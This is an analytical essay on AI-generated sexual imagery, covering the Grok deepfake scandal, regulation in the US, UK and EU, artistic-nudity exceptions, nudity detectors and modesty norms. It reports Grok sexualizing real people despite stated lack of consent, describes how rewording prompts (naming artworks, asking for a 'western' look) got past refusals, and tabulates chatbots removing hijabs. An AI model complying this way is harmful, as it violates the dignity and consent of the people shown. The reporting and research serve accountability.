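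A private deepfake can leak, and a realistic one can be mistaken for evidence of something that happened. This matters more for a provider than for any single user, because even if users published only one private deepfake in a hundred, a service that made a million of them would put ten thousand into circulation.

### What happened on Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, Musk's social network. In summer 2025 xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In December it made image generation and editing available to all users, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Anyone could then reply to a photograph of a woman they didn't know, tag Grok, and ask it to put her in a bikini. Grok posted the result as a public reply, where she and her followers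 could see it. Some users asked for transparent clothing or sexual poses, and some of the photographs were of children.

The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its study of 22 January 2026 estimated that Grok had made three million sexualized images of women and children (reported in LexisNexis 2026). The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over eleven days, and counted swimwear and underwear as sexualized. It did not look at the requests, so it could not tell how many images were edits of real people's photographs. The New York Times's own count, over nine days, was 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

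The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualized children. This estimate is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates the finding, because the group's researchers judged age by appearance and some of the images may not meet the legal definition. X has sued the group in the past, so neither side is neutral, but even 19,000 such images is a very large number for eleven days.

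Malaysia's communications regulator wrote to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January, and found both replies insufficient, according to Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported that the Malaysian regulator had complained that the companies relied mainly on users to report bad images. xAI sent journalists the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies."

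Indonesia and Malaysia both have strict pornography laws, and either could have given public morals as its only reason. The Malaysian regulator cited both offence and harm, listing "obscene" and "grossly offensive" next to "non-consensual". But Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a violation of human rights and dignity, an objection the French or Canadian government could also have made. A colleague of hers spoke of Indonesians' rights over their own images.

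The blocks were short. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January after X promised more safeguards. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, on condition that X kept its written commitments, and said it could block Grok again.

### X's remedy and the investigations

X announced its remedy on 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear or other revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Users could still generate new images of real people in such clothing, but X would block this for users who appeared to be in places where it was illegal. The opening of the Associated Press report *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) applies the geographical limit to editing as well, but the company statement quoted in the report does not.

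X treated editing a photograph as a wrong to the person in it, and generating an image as a matter of local law. One practical argument for this distinction is that a model can draw a recognizable likeness from a name alone only if the person is famous, while an editing tool works on any stranger whose photograph is online. But a convincing generated picture of an actress in her underwear harms her in much the same way as an edited one, wherever the user is.

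The remedy also covered only part of the product. Kurtenbach reports that on the morning after the announcement, free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's separate website and app. The agency's reporters also generated images of people in bikinis from a free account in California, but this does not show a breach of the geoblock, which applied only where such images were illegal.

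In a more direct test, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The test was small, but misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the results because many prompts stated the lack of consent. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) was still repeating the finding in October. In June, WIRED found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still on Grok, and xAI removed the links WIRED had identified, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The images may date from before the remedy, so their presence is better evidence about xAI's clean-up than about its filters.

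The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornography. Ofcom is therefore investigating X, where the images spread, but not xAI, whose model made them.

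Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator's case page, was last updated on 14 October and records no findings against X. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts without a completed age check could access pornography behind X's age gates. After X fixed this, Ofcom set that part of the case aside to concentrate on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse. In effect, the case is for now about harm to the people shown rather than the protection of young viewers.

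The European Union's case concerns risk management. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced on 26 January that it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before building it into the network. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". As of 3 December, she described the Commission's decision as still to come.

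California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law on 23 November. Virginia alleges that the companies deliberately left out standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. According to Rankin, the AI business, now called SpaceXSI, replied that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections. No court has yet tested these claims. The consumer protection route is unusual because the states need only prove that the companies misled or harmed consumers, not that they published an obscene or intimate image.

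### Three laws about the person shown

Publishing an adult's intimate image without consent became a federal crime in the United States only in May 2025, under the Take It Down Act. The Act applies equally to photographs and to what it calls digital forgeries, which must look authentic to a reasonable person. If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups object that the removal procedure has few protections against false requests, and that hurried platforms will therefore delete lawful pictures too.

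The Act punishes publishing intimate images and threatening to publish them, but not making them. In England and Wales, it has been an offence since January 2024 to share an intimate image, real or fake, without consent. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it. The person who types the request can therefore be guilty even if nobody else sees the picture, a case that Öhman's dilemma leaves open. Platforms have separate duties, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against intimate images and deepfakes.

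The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the AI Act and has applied since 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026).

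A provider breaks the rule if it intended its system to make such images, as the makers of "nudifier" sites do. It also breaks the rule if it offers a general system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and can produce such images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images, take account of foreseeable misuse, and correct reported misuse. The recitals, the explanatory part of the text, list much the same checks that providers already use for their default rules.

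No such tool is perfect, and the wording leaves some doubt about how often one may fail. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while the recitals accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood and match the state of the art. A provider whose filter misses one request in ten thousand probably complies if its competitors do no better, but it may stop complying if they improve and it does not.

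In April, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers with proper safeguards should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems. Legislators accepted much of this, but a provider still has to plan for foreseeable ways of getting around its safeguards. Models with public weights are the hardest case, because it is unclear whether disabling an image filter, as users of Stable Diffusion could, counts as a significant technical modification. If it does not, the developer needs a safeguard inside the model.

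| | Take It Down Act (US) | England and Wales | Regulation 2026/1744 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | People who publish; platforms that fail to remove | People who share, make or request | Providers of tools; businesses that use them for this purpose |
| A fake nobody else sees | Not covered | A crime for the maker | The tool may be unlawful |
| Must the fake look real? | Yes | Must look like a photograph or film | Yes |
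| Real person edited into underwear | Generally not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Real person edited to uncover her hair | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The European ban does not apply to private individuals, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law covers cases such as a teenager using AI to undress a classmate in a photograph. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only where someone makes them accessible to the public and they are likely to cause serious harm.

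None of this applies to the painted nude or the beach picture, so long as the women in them are invented. The EU text expressly excludes nude material that shows no identifiable person, as well as medical simulations made with the patient's consent. A nude oil painting of a named politician is still covered if her face and body are credible.

An automated tool cannot easily establish consent, because a model cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed, and the user who uploaded it has a reason to lie. The easiest way to comply with a consent requirement is a fixed ban on realistic nudes made from anyone's photograph. Such a ban also stops an artist who wants to work from pictures of herself. Most providers will accept that drawback, because the alternative is to collect and store proof of consent, which few people want an AI company to hold.

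### The first day of the European ban

On the morning of 2 December, reporters at the online publication Indicator checked the ten most-visited nudifier sites and found nine still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The sites responded to the EU ban mainly with a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent.

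To avoid undressing a real person, the reporters tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of an invented woman. None refused the picture because of its content, eight started undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Since the picture showed no real person, these results were not themselves illegal under the regulation. But a site that really checked for consent should have stopped, because no one could have proved consent for her. Mantzarlis suggests a legal safe harbour for testing with real photographs that people donate for the purpose.

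One day is too short to judge a law, and the sites may still close or lose their suppliers. The sites relied on Cloudflare and Google to operate, and at least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Regulators can put pressure on a hosting company, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the rules that already applied to Grok. But those rules apply to very large platforms, and most nudifier sites are not that large.

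### Where the agreement ends

Almost every state forbids sexual images of real children. Countries agree less about non-consensual sexual images of adults, though people often describe the ban on all such images as universal. The closest to a world rule for adults is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and calls for states to criminalize the non-consensual spread of intimate images. The convention defines an intimate image as a visual recording that was private when it was made. Deepfakes fit this definition badly because they don't record anything.

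States also disagree about what is intimate. The Grok episode was best known for bikini pictures. The EU's list covers the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and it expressly excludes partial nudity that shows none of these. American law has a similar list. English law extends to parts of the body covered only by underwear, and whether that includes a bikini is arguable. X's rule against editing real people into bikinis was therefore stricter than the law the EU later passed. An unknown but probably large share of the three million images would be lawful to generate under that law.

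None of these lists includes hair, although Grok users also asked it to remove headscarves. Australia comes closest to protecting women who wear them. Its Online Safety Act 2021 treats an image, altered or not, as intimate if it shows someone without religious or cultural attire that she always wears in public. But the image must also show her in circumstances where a reasonable person would expect privacy, so the Act may not cover an edited street photograph. In most other places she would have to rely on privacy, data protection or harassment law.

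Even countries that cooperate closely against child abuse treat sexual drawings of fictional minors differently. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that involved no real child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law that covers drawings and cartoons even when no real child exists, but in general only if they are obscene. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin held that the Constitution protects private possession of such material at home, and prosecutors appealed. England and Wales made possession of certain pornographic drawings of children a crime in 2009, with a maximum sentence of three years. Japan's child pornography law requires a real child, so it does not apply to invented characters in comics, though the general obscenity law can. In 2020 Japan's Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for computer graphics he had based on photographs of a real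 girl.

A picture of a wholly invented character cannot wrong the person shown, because no such person exists. The English test is partly about offence, since it requires that the image be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". Supporters of laws against such pictures of children argue that they harm real children. They say that abusers use the pictures for grooming, that the pictures encourage abuse, and that realistic ones waste the time of police searching for real victims. The argument about police time is strong for photorealistic images and weak for cartoons. Researchers still dispute whether fictional material makes abuse more likely. The EU's new ban on tools for child abuse images follows a directive that refers to "realistic images", which leaves most cartoons to national law.

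OpenAI's root rule on sexual content involving minors covers fiction everywhere, so it also bars some comics that are legal to sell in Tokyo.

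## When a nude counts as art

The reclining nude in oils wrongs nobody, because the woman in it is invented, and most obscenity laws don't prohibit it. A provider may still bar nudity in general, and must then decide whether to allow this picture as art. An artistic-value exception permits otherwise barred nudity or sexual content because the work has artistic merit. Courts and social networks have applied such exceptions to finished works by known artists, but a generator has to apply one to a request.

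Galleries and their visitors use four main cues to judge whether a nude is art. The first is genre, since a goddess or a bather has an accepted reason to be undressed. People also give paint and marble more latitude than photographs. They expect nudity in a museum more than at a bus shelter, and they are more tolerant if they believe the artist wanted to do more than arouse them. At the Paris Salon of 1863, Alexandre Cabanel's nude *Birth of Venus* was a success, and Napoleon III bought it. Two years later, crowds at the same exhibition jeered at Édouard Manet's *Olympia*, whose pose came from Titian but whose subject was plainly a modern prostitute.

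### Naked and nude

The British art historian Kenneth Clark gave the convention its best-known defence in *The Nude* (1956). The book opens by distinguishing the naked from the nude, in a passage quoted by the Victorian Web, a site on nineteenth-century culture. For Clark, to be naked is to be without clothes and usually somewhat embarrassed about it, while the nude is "a balanced, prosperous, and confident body" that an artist has remade. He called the nude a form of art, not a subject that painters could simply copy, as they could a tiger or a snowy landscape. According to the Met, the New York museum, he took idealization as the mark of a true nude and thought more descriptive figures merely naked.

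De Gruyter Brill's page for the book quotes Clark's remark that the nude puts the body "out of reach of time and desire". Clark still thought a nude should stir some erotic feeling, and wrote elsewhere in the book that one which stirs none at all is bad art and false morals. So even the convention's chief defender did not separate art from pornography by whether it arouses viewers.

The critic John Berger reversed Clark's distinction in *Ways of Seeing* (1972). He wrote that to be naked is to be oneself, while to be nude is to be on display for someone else, whom the painter assumes to be a man. He compared the face of a model in a famous Ingres painting with one from a "girlie magazine" and found the same expression, that of a woman charming a man she imagines looking at her. He also described a painting of Nell Gwynne, Charles II's mistress, that the king secretly commissioned from Peter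 Lely. It could nominally be a Venus and Cupid, but the guests to whom the king showed it envied him.

Berger chose his own examples, and two faces prove little about hundreds of thousands of paintings. He allowed for perhaps a hundred exceptions, including Rubens's portrait of his wife, Hélène Fourment, with a fur slipping from her shoulders. But a few good examples are enough to show that oil paint and a mythological title are no evidence of a pure motive. Clark's standard also gives odd results with image generators, which tend to draw smooth, regular bodies, so a generated pin-up may be more idealized than a serious photograph of an old woman.

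The convention is also regional. Berger thought that in Indian, Persian, African and pre-Columbian art nakedness is never supine in the European way, and that where the theme is sexual attraction the woman is likely to be as active as the man. That is too sweeping, but it fits the temples at Khajuraho in India, built between about 950 and 1050, which have couples having sex carved on their outside walls. In Japan, erotic prints of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries usually showed the lovers partly dressed, and the solitary nude on canvas was a European import. When the Paris-trained painter Kuroda Seiki exhibited one in Tokyo in 1901, the police had its lower half covered with a cloth.

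### The convention in court

In August 1981, the painter Josef Felix Müller spent three nights making three large pictures for a contemporary art exhibition in Fribourg, Switzerland. They showed men having sex with each other and with animals. Entry was free and there was no age limit. According to the Swiss government, a man complained to the authorities after his daughter, a minor, reacted violently to the paintings. A criminal court fined Müller and nine organizers 300 francs each and confiscated the pictures.

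Swiss law required the court to destroy obscene objects, but it sent Müller's paintings to a Fribourg museum, whose curator could show them only to a few serious specialists. The court relied on a 1963 ruling about seven ivory reliefs and thirty prints of antique Japanese art, in which Switzerland's highest court had held that placing such works in a museum satisfied the requirement to destroy them. The judges therefore used a museum, which usually makes a nude respectable by displaying it, to keep the paintings from the general public without destroying them.

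The Swiss courts held that art has no special status. In their view, a sexual subject is legal only if the artist's treatment makes it less offensive, and a judge should consider the "unsuspecting visitor" and need not assess the work as an art critic would. Müller argued that art deserved more protection, but lost in the European Court of Human Rights in *Müller et al. v. Switzerland* (1988). The judges upheld the fines by six votes to one and the confiscation by five to two. They accepted that freedom of expression includes art, but stressed that the exhibition had been open to everyone and had sought to attract the general public.

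An exception that depends on recognized merit may come too late for the artist. Müller had shown similar pictures in Basel in 1982 without trouble, and a Swiss court returned the confiscated ones in 1988. Judge Spielmann, dissenting, asked how a measure could be necessary in 1982 and unnecessary six years later. The majority replied, with some justification, that Müller could have asked for his paintings sooner. Spielmann's other example is harder to answer, because a Paris court convicted Charles Baudelaire over *Les Fleurs du Mal* in 1857 and France's highest court cleared him only in 1949, long after his death.

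Japanese courts have gone further in disregarding the artist's purpose. Megumi Igarashi, who works as Rokudenashiko, made plaster figures modelled on her own genitals, which a Tokyo sex shop displayed. She also sent a 3D scan of her genitals to people who had funded her work. The Irish Times' *Vagina figurines are art, not obscenity, Japanese court rules* reports that the trial court acquitted her over the figures, which she had decorated with fake fur and glitter, because they could be considered pop art. The court fined her for the scan, and an appeal court upheld both results, according to The Japan Times (2017). The Japan Times (2020) reported that she lost her final appeal on 16 July 2020, and her fine stayed at 400,000 yen.

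Igarashi argued that sending the data was itself artistic, since it let supporters make something with it. The Supreme Court of Japan held that when obscene data is visual, judges should look only at how it appears on a screen or in print. Artistic qualities visible in the image can reduce its sexual effect, but the artistic purpose of distributing it does not count. If someone generates an explicit picture as one step in a larger project and sends it to collaborators, a Japanese court would probably judge the picture without considering the project.

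### Paintings allowed, photographs not

Social networks set their own rules on nudity, and courts have mostly left those rules alone. On 27 February 2011, a French schoolteacher, Frédéric Durand-Baïssas, posted Gustave Courbet's 1866 painting *L'Origine du monde* on Facebook. The painting is a close view of a naked woman's torso and genitals. According to *L’Origine du monde et le devenir de l’art sur un réseau social*, a summary by the law firm CMS, Facebook deactivated his account a few hours later.

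His lawsuit, often remembered as a test of artistic freedom, ended without a ruling on whether a platform may ban a famous nude. In March 2018 a Paris court found Facebook at fault for closing the account without notice or reasons. *French court makes mixed ruling in Courbet ‘censorship’ case* (Stapley-Brown, 2018) reports that the court called his claim that the painting was the cause "unfounded". Higgins, a law student at New York University, explains that the plaintiff got no damages because he had been able to open another account and had not proved a serious loss of contacts. The parties later settled, and Hyperallergic's *Facebook Settles 8-Year Case With Teacher* reports that Facebook agreed to give an undisclosed sum to a street art association.

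In 2015 Facebook changed its rules to allow "photographs of paintings, sculptures, and other art that depicts nude figures", as quoted by The Art Newspaper. Photographs of real nude people remained largely forbidden, even when the photographer was an artist. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defends its strict treatment of sexual imagery as a way to keep out pictures of minors and of people who did not consent. Paintings are less likely than photographs to expose a real person in this way.

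Even works that the rule allowed were sometimes blocked. In 2018 Facebook removed a photograph of the Venus of Willendorf, a figurine about 30,000 years old, and later apologized for the error. ArtReview lists other clashes involving Vienna's museums: TikTok blocked the Albertina's account over photographs by Nobuyoshi Araki that showed a partly covered breast, and Facebook rejected works by Egon Schiele. In 2021 Vienna's tourist board put nudes from the museums on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography. The Art Newspaper's *Vienna museums open OnlyFans account for x-rated paintings* (2021) illustrates the story with Rubens's portrait of Hélène Fourment, which Berger had singled out as an exception to the usual display of women.

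The tourist board got a good deal of publicity from its OnlyFans account, and rewarded early subscribers with a city card or gallery ticket. But Artdaily's *Vienna museums resort to OnlyFans for cultural naked truth* reports that a spokesman for the Leopold Museum said the museum had not wanted an OnlyFans account and had been "forced" to look for alternatives. A visitor to the site who knew nothing else about the Rubens would have had reason to think it was pornography because of where it was shown.

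Artists' groups object that the rule depends on the medium rather than the artist's purpose. A painter can post a nude on Instagram, while a photographer with the same model, pose and purpose can't. In 2019 the photographer Spencer Tunick and the National Coalition Against Censorship, an American free-speech group, gathered about a hundred naked people outside Facebook's New York office in protest. Both are now part of Don't Delete Art, a campaign that collects works removed from social media.

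*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) examines 143 of the campaign's images, by almost 80 artists. About two thirds were photographs or photorealistic drawings, as one would expect from a rule against photographs, but the rest were neither. Artists volunteered the images, so the collection can't show how often platforms remove art, but it does suggest that painters and sculptors also risk having their work removed.

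### What a nudity detector measures

No platform has enough curators to look at every upload, so most rely on automatic detectors. A body-part detector draws boxes around what it recognizes, labels each box (for example, "exposed female breast") and gives it a confidence score. The platform blocks the picture if a score passes a threshold. *Olympia*, the beach picture and the breast self-examination diagram can all get the same label. Other detectors score the whole image without naming parts. *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on protecting children online, explains that both kinds use only visual signals and so miss dangers that depend on text in the picture or on context. They also miss context that would show a picture is harmless, because the museum wall or the doctor's instructions are usually outside the frame.

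Riccio and colleagues tested three public detectors on the 143 removed works, 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. They counted every artwork as safe, so flagging one was an error. They also tested CLIP, a model that measures how well images match phrases, with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn".

| Detector | Removed artworks flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
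|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with phrases | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

Private Detector blocked few artistic nudes, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. NudeNet blocked only 8% of the artistic nudes, but the effect of that rate depends on what people upload. If a site received 1,000 WikiArt-style nudes and 100 pornographic images, NudeNet would block about 80 of the nudes and 96 of the pornographic images, so nearly half of what it blocked would be art.

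The errors were also uneven. NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes more often than male ones. All three standard detectors flagged 81 of the WikiArt paintings, and 11 of these were by Zinaida Serebriakova, although she painted fewer than 2% of the collection. They all flagged only three of Amedeo Modigliani's 54. Further training on art and pornography improved their results on the WikiArt nudes, but each detector still flagged about 40% of the removed works. The researchers concluded that pixels alone may not be enough.

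CLIP did better on art, but its only input was still the image. The pornography it failed to flag mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting. So CLIP had partly learned to recognize a look that people associate with art, and a pornographer can copy that look.

Newer systems can describe a picture in words and compare it with a written policy. This prevents some mistakes, but the result then depends on the policy. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reproduces an automatic judge's verdict on a generated picture of a nude statue. The judge correctly described a white female statue but made no allowance for its being a sculpture, and marked it as a violation because its breasts and buttocks were visible.

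*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image filters that follow changing policies, includes settings for a family site, a medical reference and a museum archive. Under some of these settings, an artistic context can make an otherwise blocked image acceptable. To qualify, the image must be "a recognized work of art", a category that includes high-art photography as well as oil painting and sculpture. This definition suits an archive, but an image that a model has just generated isn't a recognized work of art.

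Policy writers can also identify art correctly and still ban it. The social media policy in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has a separate label for non-sexual nudity that explicitly includes artistic and editorial pictures, but it bans them from posts. The separate label at least lets a platform decide to allow artistic nudity without changing its rule on pornography.

### How image generators treat art nudes

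*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about generators. The study tested 161 prompts on three Stability AI models, Midjourney, and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 as offered by Microsoft. Every model refused every prompt containing "nude" or a related word, including requests for a new version of Modigliani's *Reclining Nude* and for an image of visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum.

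Prompts that named a work without using the word often succeeded. The Stability AI models and Midjourney produced nude versions of Botticelli's *Birth of Venus*, Titian's *Venus of Urbino* and Michelangelo's *David*, and the images passed their image checks. This suggests that the prompt filter was a word list and that the image check was more tolerant. DALL·E 3 was stricter and interfered with 83% of the prompts about artistic nudity. Four of the five models also refused to draw a breastfeeding baby, so the breast diagram may well have failed too.

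Riccio and colleagues ran each prompt only once, and providers have since replaced or updated most of these models, so the figures don't show how often models refuse today. Their comparison of written rules is also dated. At the time, OpenAI and Midjourney barred even non-explicit nudity, while Stability AI, Microsoft and Adobe mentioned only explicit nudity.

Written rules have since become more permissive toward art. OpenAI's Model Spec allows sensitive content in artistic contexts, and Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 permits exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary and scientific purposes. Stability AI's policy of July 2025 bars sexually explicit content, which does not necessarily include a plain nude. There is now a good case that all three policies allow the reclining nude, but a provider's separate filters may still block it. Small vendors have noticed this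 difference between policies and filters. *Unlocking Adult AI* (Dressen, 2026) promotes a tool for "uncensored, tasteful" Renaissance paintings and Greek sculptures. The advertisement's headline includes both "adult" and "fine art", roughly the combination that worries cautious providers.

### Whether the exception carries over

The argument for extending the exception for art to AI tools is that people may paint and exhibit nudes because the works are art, and a generated nude can also be art, so the tool should make it. Whether this argument holds depends on which feature of art justified the exception.

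If the justification was the place of display, a tool can't check it, because it can't tell whether the picture will be hung in a gallery or emailed to a colleague. But place mattered in Müller's case because children and unsuspecting visitors could walk in. An adult who asks for a nude and looks at it alone is neither a child nor unsuspecting, so this consideration favours the adult user even outside a museum.

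Purpose is harder to establish. Anyone can add "in the style of Titian" to a prompt, and users who want pornography will learn to do so. Yet Lely's Venus shows that painters and patrons used the same trick, and the Swiss and Japanese courts gave the artist's purpose little weight anyway. A museum can at least look at an artist's career and ask questions, but an AI tool has only the prompt and perhaps some earlier chats. An exception that depends on proof of purpose will therefore mostly benefit people who know what to type.

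The rule based on medium transfers worst to image generators. A host has some reason to treat a photograph differently, since a real person stood in front of the camera. But a generator produces a photorealistic beach scene and an oil painting with the same AI model, and nobody posed for either. A user could also generate an oil painting and then make it photorealistic with an editing tool. The provider needs to know whether the picture shows an identifiable person and whether that person looks like a minor. Photorealism still matters for deepfakes, but it is a poor measure of artistic value.

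The remaining test is merit, which American law judges by the work as a whole. A prompt filter runs before the image exists, so it has no work to assess. A check on the finished image does have a work to assess, but no critic has seen the image and the public has had no time to change its mind about it. Some people also deny that a generated picture can have artistic merit. May (2026) reports in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* that a Belfast gallery's showing of AI-generated art that year split creatives down the middle.

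Artists use image generators as a medium, and some have used them to make nudes. In 2018, Robbie Barrat trained a neural network on thousands of painted nudes and published the results, which look like melting heaps of flesh. Others generate figures to plan a composition before they hire a model. A blanket refusal to generate nudes keeps artists from using the medium for a subject that art schools have taught for centuries.

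Suppose three people have identical pictures of a reclining nude. Anna painted hers over six weeks and then photographed the canvas. Ben, also a painter, generated his as a study for a larger work. Carl generated his because it arouses him.

A gallery can infer something about Anna's purpose from the six weeks she spent on her picture, since there are easier ways to get an erotic one. Ben's ten seconds provide no such evidence. He and Carl send identical requests and receive identical files, so no filter on the prompt or the image can tell them apart. The provider could ask what the picture is for, but both would choose "artistic study". It could search their earlier chats, but that would be intrusive and often misleading, because painters have sexual interests too.

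So the provider must serve both men or neither. Refusing them would deprive Ben of his study without protecting any real person or unwilling viewer, and Carl can find a similar picture on a museum's website. The best argument for refusing is that if 99 of every 100 such requests come from people like Carl, the provider is running a service for erotic pictures in the style of oil paintings, and it may not want that business. It is entitled to refuse for that reason, but it should then say that it doesn't want to supply erotic pictures, rather than claim without evidence that Ben's picture is not art.

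If Ben and Carl both ask for a detailed picture of a sex act, the provider still can't tell them apart, but because the picture is more explicit, more laws apply and providing it by mistake would upset more people. A provider can therefore set its default by how explicit the picture is and whether it shows a real person, and allow plain nudity of invented adults in any medium. The tool would then seldom have to decide what art is. But this rule would also allow the photorealistic topless woman on the beach, which many users would find much harder to accept than the oil painting.

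## How norms of modesty and depiction differ between and within regions

A topless woman on a beach would bother few people in Nice and many in Jakarta. People usually attribute such differences to culture. That word can mean a country's law, the custom of most people there, the rule of a religion, or one person's own view, and these often conflict.

Norms on women's headscarves differ within Turkey. Turkish law long discouraged them, and most civil servants could not wear one at work until 2013. The main schools of Islamic law tell a woman to cover her hair in front of men outside her close family. Custom is divided. University of Michigan researchers surveyed people in seven mostly Muslim countries between 2011 and 2013, and the Pew Research Center published the results in 2014. The researchers showed drawings of six women, from fully veiled to bareheaded, and asked which was dressed most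 appropriately for public places. In Turkey, 46% chose a scarf that hid all the hair but not the face, 17% chose a looser scarf, and 32% chose the bare head. We can't infer a particular Turkish woman's views from any of this, and she may cover her own hair without thinking that other women should.

Countries can have opposite laws on the same garment. France has barred headscarves from state schools since 2004. Iran made them compulsory for women in public in the early 1980s, though many women in Tehran stopped complying after the protests of 2022. An AI provider that inferred people's views from their country's laws would misjudge those women, as well as French pupils who put their headscarves back on when they leave school.

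### Who may see what

Norms of modesty cover which parts of a person others may see, who may see them, and where, not just how much skin is bare. A Muslim woman who covers her hair on the street normally uncovers it at home in front of her brothers, and Islamic jurists let a doctor see whatever a treatment requires. At Japanese hot springs, strangers of the same sex bathe naked together, yet many baths turn away people with tattoos. In 2017 YouTube restricted videos of Zulu and Swazi ceremonies in which young women dance bare-breasted. It lifted the restrictions after cultural groups protested that the traditional dress was not sexual.

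A nudity detector would give the dancers a much higher score than a woman with uncovered hair, but for a woman who wears the hijab, a headscarf that covers the hair and neck, the bare head may be more serious.

Modesty norms can also depend on who is looking, and a picture fixes only what is visible. If a woman lets her sister photograph her without her scarf, she has shown her hair to one person, but anyone can see it if the sister posts the photograph. When an AI tool edits the scarf out of a photograph, the woman never showed her hair even to the camera. The tool invents the hair, but people who know her will take it for hers, so she no longer decides who sees her uncovered.

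The beach picture shows no real person, so no woman's own modesty is at stake. But some modesty norms also apply to the viewer. The Qur'an tells believing men to lower their gaze before it tells women to cover themselves, and a devout man may not want to see bare breasts even if the woman isn't real. That is a good reason for a tool not to show him the picture unasked, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from his neighbour.

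Muslim women disagree about what covering should look like. *Unveiling the global hijab discourse on Instagram*, a study of posts about the headscarf, describes the "hijabista", a woman who combines modest dress with fashion. Other women think a scarf chosen to attract attention defeats the purpose of wearing one. A tool asked for "a modest Muslim woman" has to draw one version or another, and a more cautious filter won't help determine which.

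### The hijab-removal tests

In tests published around the start of October 2026, the Guardian's US operation asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated image of a woman, so the test exposed no real person. The newspaper ran the test because Julien Odoul, a French far-right politician in the National Rally, had posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman that had been doctored to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It is unclear what software made that picture. The results below come from *AI chatbots remove hijabs from images in Guardian tests* (Young, 2026).

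| Tool | Woman's hijab | Woman's dress | Sikh man's turban | Nun's habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Removed | Refused | Removed | Removed |
| Grok | Removed | Refused, then offered underwear or a "partial reveal" | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini | Refused, then removed when asked for a more "western" look | Not reported | Refused, then removed when asked for a more western look | Removed |
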